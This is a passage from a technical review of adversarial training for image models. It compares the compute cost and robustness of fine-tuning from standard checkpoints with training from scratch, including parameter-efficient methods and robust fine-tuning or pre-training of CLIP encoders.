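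Both groups found that starting from standard-trained weights gives a more robust model than starting from random ones. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-B trained from random weights had only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images, so it was failing to fit even the data it was trained on. Standard pre-training raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. That is much more than Singh and colleagues gained, but the pre-trained networks had also seen over a million extra images. In Singh and colleagues' ablation, the checkpoint had been trained on the same ImageNet images that the adversarial stage used, so the gain came from the starting weights alone.

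Mo and colleagues also found that adversarial training can be unstable even when it starts from standard-trained weights. Without gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, the gradients of ViT-B and the small transformer DeiT-S exploded at the very beginning of adversarial training. Both networks finished with 10% accuracy on both ten-class datasets, the same as guessing. With clipping, ViT-B reached 48.3% and DeiT-S 47.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swin-B trained successfully either way, and clipping raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than half a point.

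The choice of optimizer could still severely reduce Swin-B's robustness. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for two optimizers and two learning-rate schedules. The stepwise schedule starts at the full rate and cuts it near the end of training, while a cyclic schedule normally raises the rate from a low value and then lowers it.

| Optimizer and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, ImageNette | Swin-B, ImageNette |
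|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.2% | 45.2% | 66.8% | 72.4% |
| AdamW, stepwise | 46.8% | 10.0% | 59.4% | 10.0% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.9% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| SGD, stepwise | 49.1% | 46.9% | 67.0% | 74.6% |

Mo and colleagues found that Swin-B collapsed only when they combined AdamW with the stepwise schedule. The network learned when they changed either one, even with the full 8/255 budget applied from the first epoch. This result is relevant to the collapse that Ngnawé and colleagues saw after an abrupt switch, since they also used AdamW at a high learning rate. A developer whose run collapses can therefore try gradient clipping, SGD or a slower rise in the learning rate before concluding that the budget has to grow gradually. None of these fixes has been shown to work on small datasets with very similar classes.

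### The current leaders

All of these results fall short of the best in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tables. The CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 is Bartoldson and colleagues' Wide ResNet 94-16, with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet leader at 4/255 is a large Swin transformer from *MIMIR*, with 78.6% clean accuracy and 59.7% under AutoAttack. Another large Swin, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, is 0.1 points behind.

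The tables do not list starting weights or training length. The top CIFAR-10 model appears to rank first because of its size and its synthetic training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that gains from scaling on CIFAR-10 level off near 90% robust accuracy, partly because some adversarial images also fool people.

Several fine-tuned networks further down the CIFAR-10 table started from robust weights, so their results don't show how robust a standard-trained network would become with the same fine-tuning. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained a large XCiT on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs and reached 57.6% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their robust ConvNeXt-B, also for 20 epochs, and reached 58.2% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy.

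Models initialised from standard-trained weights rank much higher on the ImageNet leaderboard. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L is seventh with 57.7%, two points behind the leader. The table lists their other entries, which all started from standard-trained weights and have a convolutional stem.

| Place | Network | Adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
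| 9 | ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| 12 | ViT-B | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| 14 | ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| 16 | ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| 18 | ViT-S | 300 | 72.6% | 48.1% |

The ConvNeXt-S result is the most encouraging for a developer with limited compute. After 50 adversarial epochs, it scores nearly five points higher than the large XCiT, which has twice as many weights and was trained for 110 epochs, though with a one-step attack. Model size matters more than training length here, since ConvNeXt-S also scores higher than the smaller ConvNeXt-T, which was trained six times as long.

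These standings are not fully up to date. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. On ImageNet, newer work still starts from pre-trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes large networks pre-trained on unlabeled images. It also uses features from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as an extra training signal, and reports that this improves both clean and robust accuracy.

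## How much compute is saved when every cost is counted

Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning use about 20 times less compute than a 200-epoch adversarial run if the standard checkpoint already exists. If the developer has to train that checkpoint first, the saving falls to a factor of about seven, or 3.5 when compared with an adversarial run stopped halfway. Some faster methods of training from scratch need less compute than the fine-tuning stage alone.

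### The cost formulas

Suppose the attack has $K$ steps, training from scratch lasts $N$ epochs and fine-tuning lasts $n$ epochs. Let $P$ be the number of ordinary epochs needed to produce the standard checkpoint. By the K+1 rule, the costs in standard-epoch equivalents are

$$C_{\text{scratch}} = N(K+1), \qquad C_{\text{fine-tuning}} = P + n(K+1)$$

$P$ is zero only if the developer can download the checkpoint or has already trained it for another purpose. In the table, ten epochs of fine-tuning with a ten-step attack takes 110 units of compute, or 310 if the 200 epochs of ordinary training are counted.

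| Adversarial training from scratch | Cost | Saving, checkpoint exists | Saving, 200 ordinary epochs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs | 2,200 | 20 times | 7.1 times |
| Stopped at epoch 100 | 1,100 | 10 times | 3.5 times |
| 40 epochs on a fast schedule | 440 | 4 times | 1.4 times |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for CIFAR-10, because the most robust checkpoint in Rice and colleagues' run came just after epoch 100. The last row is also realistic, since the 69-minute PGD-7 run by Wong and colleagues lasted about 40 epochs at their measured speed. That run's fast schedule shortens ordinary training too. With 40 ordinary epochs instead of 200, fine-tuning takes 150 units, about a third of the compute of the 40-epoch adversarial run.

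If ordinary training lasts as long as adversarial training would have, fine-tuning against a K-step attack reduces total compute by a factor of less than K+1, however short the fine-tuning is. That limit is 11 for a ten-step attack but only 3 for a two-step attack like the one Singh and colleagues used on ImageNet, so fine-tuning saves least when the attack already takes little compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues use a lower count of 7.7 units for an epoch of PGD-10. With that count, the factor of 7.1 falls to 5.5. The factor of 20 does not change, because it compares adversarial epochs with adversarial epochs.

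### The published times

Jeddi and colleagues report an eightfold to tenfold saving, but this figure doesn't count the ordinary training. The table lists their training times, with two added rows for ImageNet's ordinary training and the total time for fine-tuning.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from scratch | 5,418 min | about 5,000 min | about 280 h |
| Free | 785 min | 780 min | 52 h |
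| YOPO | 476 min | not listed | not listed |
| ATTA, one step | 134 min | not listed | not listed |
| Single-step | 12 min | not listed | 12 h |
| Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 486 min | 486 min | 32 h |
| Ordinary training | 780 min | about 750 min | about 50 h (estimate) |
| Fine-tuning and ordinary training | about 1,270 min | about 1,240 min | about 82 h |

Fine-tuning alone is 11 times faster than PGD training on CIFAR-10, 10 times faster on CIFAR-100 and 9 times faster on ImageNet. When the time for ordinary training is included, these factors fall to 4.3, 4.0 and 3.4. If PGD training on CIFAR-10 had stopped halfway, fine-tuning would be 5.6 times faster with an existing checkpoint and 2.1 times faster without one.

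The ImageNet estimate is based on the "free" method, which takes about as long as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 hours to train a ResNet-50 with it on four GPUs. Jeddi and colleagues downloaded the checkpoint they fine-tuned, so they used no compute to train it. The same is true of their checkpoint trained on a billion images, which few developers could reproduce.

The times come from several papers, and so from different machines and networks. Shafahi and colleagues measured the 5,418 and 780 minutes on a Wide ResNet 32-10. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned the slightly shallower 28-10 and name no hardware. The public code for PGD training took 205 epochs when Wong and colleagues reran it, so 5,418 minutes is about 26 minutes per epoch. Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuning took 49 minutes per epoch on the smaller network, so they must have used a slower machine, more attack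 steps or less efficient code. At 26 minutes per epoch, fine-tuning would have taken about 260 minutes, and the saving would be about 20 times, which matches the formula, or 5 times with ordinary training included.

The 280 hours for ImageNet may be an extrapolation rather than a measurement. Fine-tuning took 3.2 hours per epoch. At that speed, 90 epochs, a common length for training a ResNet-50, would take 288 hours. If Jeddi and colleagues calculated the figure this way, the factor of nine is just the ratio of 90 epochs to 10.

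### When a faster method from scratch is the better buy

Most of single-step training's apparent lead over everything else in the table comes from changes other than the attack. Wong and colleagues trained in 12 minutes, about 1/400 of the 4,966 minutes that the public PGD code took on their hardware. Based on their measurements per epoch, the speedup is the product of three factors: a smaller network and 16-bit arithmetic make each PGD-7 epoch about 14 times faster, the single-step attack makes it another 4 times faster, and the shorter schedule has about a seventh as many epochs. Someone fine-tuning an ordinary network could also use a small network and 16-bit arithmetic.

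Even so, single-step training needs less compute on equal terms. It takes about 60 units (30 epochs at two units each), while ten epochs of fine-tuning take 80 units with PGD-7 and 110 with PGD-10, even without counting the compute used to train the checkpoint. The extra compute is justified only if fine-tuning produces a better network.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning is arguably worth the 20 hours it takes beyond Wong and colleagues' fast training. Both methods used a ResNet-50, and fine-tuning gave 8.5 points more clean accuracy at nearly the same robust accuracy. It also took 20 hours less than free training and gave five points more clean accuracy. These hours are only roughly comparable, since Wong and colleagues also saved time by training on smaller images at first. If the developer also has to train the checkpoint, fine-tuning takes about 82 hours in total, compared with 12 for fast training,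 which is a lot of time for the extra clean accuracy.

The case for fine-tuning is weaker on CIFAR-10. One-step ATTA took 134 minutes and came within 0.7 points of the recipe's robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Unless Zheng and colleagues had a much faster machine, ATTA reaches similar robustness with less compute than the recipe, even when a standard checkpoint is already available.

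Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when a good checkpoint already exists, its pre-training would be hard to repeat, and clean accuracy matters. For a developer starting from scratch on a small dataset, single-step training or PGD on a fast schedule is worth considering first. When robustness matters most, an early-stopped run from scratch is the better choice, since it was about six points more robust on CIFAR-10. Delayed adversarial training is a compromise, and its reported saving of about half already accounts for the epochs of standard training.

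Fine-tuning could also use a single-step attack, which needs less compute. Ten epochs would then take 20 units instead of 110, but the developer would have to watch for the sudden failures that affect single-step training.

### Learning-rate search and reuse

Published training times usually cover one successful run, but a developer rarely finds good settings at the first attempt. If both methods need $R$ runs, the saving is

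$$\frac{R\,N(K+1)}{P + R\,n(K+1)}$$

Ordinary training happens only once, so the saving grows with the number of fine-tuning runs. In the 200-epoch example, the saving is 7.1 times for one run, 14.7 for five and 18.3 for twenty, at which point the compute used to train the checkpoint is almost negligible. The same formula applies when a developer makes several final models from one checkpoint, for example with different perturbation budgets.

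Fine-tuning saves less if training from scratch has a well-tested recipe and fine-tuning does not. Ten trial runs of fine-tuning plus the ordinary training use 1,300 units, and a single 200-epoch run from scratch uses only 1.7 times as much. With twenty trials, fine-tuning uses more than training from scratch. A new architecture is likely to need such trials, since learning rates for adversarial fine-tuning don't transfer reliably between networks. Searching over checkpoints as well adds more runs, and in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, five-epoch tests were poor predictors of which checkpoints did best after 50 epochs.

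Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured how much a hyperparameter search can grow. They trained networks on clean images and then on adversarial ones, for 16 epochs in total. Allowing the two phases to have different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes raised the number of possible settings eightfold, from 320 to 2,560. On average, the best of these had only 9% lower clean error and 5% lower adversarial error, in relative terms, than the best settings shared by both phases. The whole study covered 19,208 configurations and took about 50,000 GPU hours.

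The largest improvements came from lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. This fits the idea that an ordinary network needs only limited changes. Mendes and colleagues tried only two learning rates, 0.1 and 0.01, so their results suggest that lowering the rate helps but don't show which rate is best.

Mendes and colleagues also reduced the compute needed for the search by testing settings with a weaker attack. Results with five or ten attack steps had a correlation above 80%, and usually above 90%, with results from 20 steps. Single-step training was less reliable, with correlations as low as 53% at larger perturbation budgets. They then let an automatic search choose both the number of epochs and the number of attack steps for each trial. It found equally good settings up to 2.1 times as fast as the same search choosing just the number of epochs, although on ImageNet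 it was only 1.3 times as fast.

Many researchers search fewer hyperparameter settings when training is adversarial. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports 32 trial runs per dataset for ordinary networks but a smaller search on some datasets for robust ones, because PGD-10 training took about ten times as much compute. Searching less saves time but may leave the robust networks less well tuned, which weakens any comparison with the ordinary ones.

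### Failed runs and testing

The compute used by a failed run counts toward the total. If a quarter of runs fail, the developer needs 1.33 attempts on average for each success. In the example, a failed fine-tuning run wastes at most 110 units and leaves the checkpoint intact, while a failed run from scratch can waste up to 2,200. Developers can often detect a failure early. Wong and colleagues monitored accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped when it collapsed. With a step size that otherwise led to 0% robust accuracy, stopping early produced a network with 40.4%.

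Testing can take more compute than training. A 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images needs 200,000 forward and backward passes, as many as four ordinary epochs. Wong and colleagues tested their network with 50 steps and ten restarts, which takes the equivalent of up to 100 epochs, compared with roughly 60 to train it. Ngnawé and colleagues tested most of their networks with ten attack steps and used AutoAttack, which they say takes more compute, for only a few Swin results.

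Both methods need the same test, and including it reduces the relative saving. In the 200-epoch example, adding 100 units for the test to each method's total lowers the factor of 20 to 11 and the factor of 7.1 to 5.6. When searching for the best settings, the developer can compare them with a short PGD attack on held-out images and run the full test only on the final network.

### Updating only some of the weights

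Several newer methods change only a small part of the network during adversarial fine-tuning. The best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

Training updates only $A$ and $B$. For a 768 by 768 matrix $W$ in a ViT-B and a rank $r$ of 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain 49,152 numbers, about 8% of the 589,824 in $W$. The optimizer therefore needs less memory, and a developer with many robust versions of one network can store the original once and a small set of changes for each version.

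Freezing layers does not reduce the compute needed for the attack, however, because every attack step must still run forward through the whole network and back to the image. It saves only the calculation of the frozen weights' gradients, which happens once per batch. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, a PGD-10 update takes as much compute as 23 forward passes, 20 for the attack and three for the weight update. Freezing every weight would save one of the 23, or about 4%.

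*FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a saving of about 25% in training time. Its method extends LoRA to the network's input and output layers and puts a small normalization layer before each LoRA module, because the researchers found especially large differences between the normalization layers of ordinary and robust ViTs. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents HyperAT, which uses an extra network to generate LoRA weights. SAFT, a method from Wang and colleagues, updates only the weights with the largest adversarial gradients.

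All three groups fine-tuned a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs at 8/255. But their set-ups otherwise differ, so the rows are comparable only within each group.

| Group | Weights updated | Number updated | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | All | 85.2 million | 82.8% | 48.3% | 11.2 h |
| | LoRA | 4.7 million | 84.1% | 45.1% | 8.1 h |
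| | FullLoRA | 4.9 million | 87.2% | 47.0% | 8.4 h |
| Wang and colleagues | All | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 4.9 h |
| | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 7.1 h |
| | SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 4.8 h |
| Lv and colleagues | All | 85.2 million | 87.2% | 48.6% | not reported |
| | LoRA | 9.4 million | 87.9% | 47.3% | not reported |
| | HyperAT | 18.3 million | 85.5% | 50.3% | not reported |

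LoRA shortened training by 27% in one group's measurements and lengthened it by 46% in another's. How the attack is programmed could explain much of the difference. A simple program calculates the gradients of all trainable weights at every attack step and then discards them. Each of the 11 rounds then uses as much compute as three forward passes instead of two, for a total of 33. Freezing the weights reduces the total to 22, a third less. Yuan and colleagues' fastest run, which updated only the layer that first processes the image patches, took 34% less time than full fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, a developer could get most of the speed-up without LoRA by having the attack calculate only the image gradient.

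The extra modules also add training time. Yuan and colleagues also tested Aurora and UniPELT, which update at most 13% of the weights but took 11.5 and 13.1 hours, longer than full fine-tuning.

FullLoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning on all five datasets that Yuan and colleagues tested, by 1.3 to 3.6 points under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, FullLoRA reached 45.2% robust accuracy in 153 hours, while full fine-tuning reached 47.4% in 207 hours. FullLoRA's clean accuracy was more than four points higher on CIFAR-10 and about the same on the other four datasets.

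Wang and colleagues found much larger losses in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes of small images. The version of LoRA with normalization layers had 5.7% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 14.9% for full fine-tuning and 14.3% for SAFT. Yuan and colleagues had reported 20.8% for FullLoRA and 22.1% for full fine-tuning on the same dataset. A difference in learning rates may explain why LoRA did so much worse in the Wang study. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues give a single rate of 0.04 for their experiments. If they also used that rate for LoRA, their results probably overstate SAFT's lead over LoRA, and switching to LoRA would require a new learning-rate search.

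HyperAT's gain in robustness seems to come mostly from its choice of losses. It trains with four adversarial losses, picking one at random for each batch, and averages the four resulting sets of LoRA weights. Plain LoRA with only one of these losses, DKL, reached 50.4% under AutoAttack, slightly more than HyperAT. It used half as many trainable weights, but its clean accuracy was two points lower. Lv and colleagues describe HyperAT as efficient because it learns four methods in one run instead of four separate runs. That helps only a developer who would otherwise have trained all four, and every batch still needs a complete attack.

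SAFT's robustness also varied by network. It slightly beat full fine-tuning on ViT-B but was about two points behind on the smaller ViT-S and nearly three behind on Swin-B. Wang and colleagues state that it saves no time. The 4.8 hours appear to leave out the preliminary epoch that selects the weights, and counting that epoch would make SAFT slightly slower than full fine-tuning.

To save time, a method has to use fewer passes through the network or less compute per pass. When Yuan and colleagues combined FullLoRA with AGAT, an earlier method that drops less important image patches during training, training time fell from 8.4 to 3.9 hours, but AutoAttack accuracy also fell, from 46.9% to 41.0%. None of these methods shortens the run either. They train for 40 epochs with PGD-10, which takes about 440 units, four times as much as the ten-epoch recipe.

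The memory saving is small for a network of this size. SAFT lowered peak memory only from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB, because most of the memory holds activations, which the backward pass needs whether or not the weights change. The optimizer's share of memory grows with the network. Adam stores two extra four-byte numbers for every weight it updates, so updating only a fraction $\rho$ of $N_w$ weights saves at least $8N_w(1-\rho)$ bytes. Wang and colleagues calculate that this is 0.6 GiB for ViT-B but 42 GiB for a vision model with 5.9 billion weights, which could determine whether fine-tuning fits on one GPU.

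## Fine-tuning large vision-language and language models

A developer can get a robust CIFAR-10 network in hours or days, either by fine-tuning an ordinary one or by training a new one, but retraining is rarely an option for the largest pre-trained models. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the cost-effective way to make CLIP robust, and adversarial training from scratch as computationally intensive. Light fine-tuning makes CLIP far more robust, but two projects that used adversarial pre-training on web-scale data got much better results.

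OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. CLIP can then classify images without training on the specific classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's.

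### TeCoA and FARE

Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$. The score of class $k$ for image $x$ is the cosine similarity

$$f_k(\phi,x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, dates from 2022. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder on labelled images, usually ImageNet:

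$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(\phi,z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\phi,z)}}$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the class sentences as a fixed output layer.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) object in *Robust CLIP* that this loss involves only the sentences for ImageNet's thousand classes, so fine-tuning can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The loss also depends only on the direction of an embedding. Fine-tuning could double the length of every embedding without changing the loss, but a chat model that takes these embeddings as input would then receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

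Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The embedding of the attacked image therefore has to stay close to the original embedding of the clean image. The clean image is also an allowed value of $z$, so a low loss keeps clean embeddings close to their originals too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves by a distance $D$, its cosine similarity with any sentence changes by at most $2D/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity changes by at most 0.1.

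Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, with both methods for two epochs on ImageNet, using PGD-10. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The K+1 rule gives the same figure, since fine-tuning takes 28 million image passes and CLIP's 32 epochs took 12.8 billion.

The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under two APGD attacks at 2/255 and at 4/255.

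| Image encoder | Training budget | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% / 62.3% / 37.3% | 60.0% / 43.6% / 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% / 46.1% / 16.6% | 67.0% / 43.1% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% / 60.6% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 42.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% / 52.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 45.9% / 32.4% |

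Two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning give the encoder a useful amount of robustness, where it had none before. TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it uses in training, and at the smaller perturbation budget it also beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images. On the other datasets, TeCoA loses 13 to 19 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 6 to 12.

FARE's half-point lead in the bottom right of the table means little. It comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which neither encoder does better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods score 31%, and FARE's advantage is in clean accuracy.

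That advantage carries over to LLaVA, an open chat model that passes CLIP's image features to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in the robust encoders without retraining anything else and scored LLaVA's image captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. On COCO photographs, the clean score fell from 115.5 with the original CLIP to 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 3.1 with the original CLIP, 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA. They also made 150 attempts to force LLaVA to output a chosen sentence, which all succeeded with the original encoder and all failed with either robust one.

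### AdvFLYP and the pre-training objective

TeCoA turns CLIP into a classifier during fine-tuning, although CLIP learned by matching images to captions. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this mismatch damages the encoder. Their method, AdvFLYP, goes back to CLIP's original loss and applies it to attacked images. For a batch of $N$ images with captions, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

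$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates right from wrong matches. The left-hand fraction compares an image with all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one compares a caption with all the images. Each image also serves as a wrong answer for the other captions, so the attack chooses the perturbations for the whole batch together.

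CLIP's training data are not public, so Xing and colleagues used one million captioned images from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. They trained a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, using PGD-2 with a budget of only 1/255, and stopped once robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had not improved for ten epochs. A run therefore normally lasts at least eleven epochs, or about 33 million image passes. This is close to the 28 million for FARE's two epochs, which use a stronger attack.

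A fuller version adds two penalties. One keeps the embeddings of attacked images close to the original CLIP's embeddings and to those of the clean images, and the other does the same for the matching probabilities. In the paper's tests, the embedding penalty mainly protected clean accuracy, and the probability penalty mainly raised robust accuracy.

The table shows averages over 14 datasets. PMG-AFT extends TeCoA with a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's predictions. TGA-ZSR uses text to guide which parts of an image the encoder attends to.

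| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% | not listed |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | not listed |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 2.3% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 0.1% | not listed |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% | 4.0% |

AdvFLYP beats TeCoA by about three points on both clean and attacked images, and the penalties add more. The objective accounts for only part of this gain. Xing and colleagues also trained with the same loss on ImageNet images captioned by another model, and the result was better than earlier methods but worse than with web images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares all the methods on the same training images, fine-tuning with each on CC3M, another set of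 captioned web images. AdvFLYP again had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA, and FARE's was higher still on most of the datasets.

FARE's 21.0% probably understates what the method can do, because FARE tends to give up robustness for clean accuracy when trained against small perturbations. In Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments, FARE was 6.5 points behind TeCoA against 4/255 attacks when both had trained at 2/255, but level with it when both had trained at 4/255.

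TGA-ZSR's measured robustness depended on the attack. Its accuracy was 37.9% under ten-step PGD, higher than that of AdvFLYP without penalties, but almost zero under AutoAttack.

### Very small budgets

Much of the work on CLIP uses a perturbation budget of 1/255 or 2/255, compared with the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains with PGD-2 at 1/255, following TeCoA, and with PGD-10 at 2/255, following FARE.

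AdvFLYP's robust accuracy falls from 34.9% at a perturbation size of 1/255 to 19.0% at 2/255 and 4.2% at 4/255, the usual size for ImageNet. The network is small and was trained only on perturbations up to 1/255, so the drop doesn't show a weakness in the objective. Schlarmann and colleagues' larger encoders, trained at 4/255, kept about 32% at that size on a similar set of datasets. But CLIP's robust accuracy at 1/255 can't be compared directly with ImageNet results at 4/255.

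### Adversarial pre-training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained image encoders on attacked images from the beginning, which takes more compute than fine-tuning a standard-trained model. Their framework, AdvXL, reduces the compute by starting with small images and weak attacks. Their largest run trained a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images. The model first processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels with PGD-2, then 38.4 million at the normal 224 pixels with PGD-3, and finally 6.4 million at 336.

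AdvXL's network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. It used about 12 times as much compute as the best earlier network, which reached 59.6% under the same attack.

In tests on a smaller ViT-B, pre-training with one attack step instead of three used half the compute and gave the same final robust accuracy, 52.5% under PGD-20. Using one step in the final stage as well lowered accuracy to 50.6%. As in Li, Jana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, a network already trained on weak attacks needs only a short run on strong ones.

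AdvXL does not isolate the effect of starting weights, however, because it also differs greatly in scale from its nearest fine-tuned competitor, the ConvNeXt-L that Singh and colleagues adversarially trained from a standard checkpoint to 57.7% robust accuracy. AdvXL's adversarial training took 35 times as much compute, its network has five times as many parameters, and its training set is about a thousand times as large. In AdvXL's own experiments, changing only the data made a modest difference. Training a ViT-L on ImageNet-21k instead of standard ImageNet, with the same number of samples, raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.7% to 56.1%. Moving to 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M, with five times the original compute, raised it to 62.2%.

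### The direct comparison with fine-tuned CLIP

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared adversarial pre-training with TeCoA and FARE on the same zero-shot tests. They trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from DataComp-1B, using 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. Over these stages, the attack grew from two steps to four and its budget from 4/255 to 8/255. They froze the text encoder, which had already been trained on clean data.

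Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under two APGD attacks at 4/255. The middle column shows averages over nine datasets, including Stanford Cars. TeCoA and FARE were trained at 4/255.

| Image encoder | ImageNet | Nine other datasets | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% / 0.0% | 72.7% / 0.0% | 79.4% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% / 42.5% | 47.8% / 23.3% | 37.8% / 8.5% |
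| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 63.8% / 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% / 60.0% | 73.0% / 56.3% | 91.7% / 88.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than TeCoA at the same clean accuracy. On the other datasets the gap is more than 30 points, and ΔCLIP matches the original CLIP's clean accuracy, while the fine-tuned encoders fall far short of it. The one exception is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where ΔCLIP has 5.0% robust accuracy and FARE has 11.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for two epochs on ImageNet makes the encoders overfit to it. The results on Cars support this, since FARE still recognizes most of the car models without an attack but has hardly any robustness on them.

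Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Under the K+1 rule, with each pass weighted by pixel count, this training equals about 7.3 billion passes at 224-pixel resolution. That is about 260 times FARE's 28 million, without accounting for ΔCLIP's larger network.

If CLIP's own pre-training is counted, adversarially fine-tuning CLIP probably takes roughly as much compute in total as pre-training ΔCLIP. CLIP's 12.8 billion ordinary passes outnumber ΔCLIP's 7.3 billion adversarial ones, but ΔCLIP has a larger encoder. ΔCLIP saved compute by using small images, and ordinary pre-training on the same schedule would take only about 2.1 billion passes. Adversarial pre-training therefore multiplied the compute by about 3.5, less than the five to ten times that Wang and colleagues give as usual for adversarial training. An organisation that already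 plans to pre-train a model of this kind could consider doing so adversarially. For anyone who starts from a downloaded CLIP, fine-tuning still takes hundreds of times less compute.

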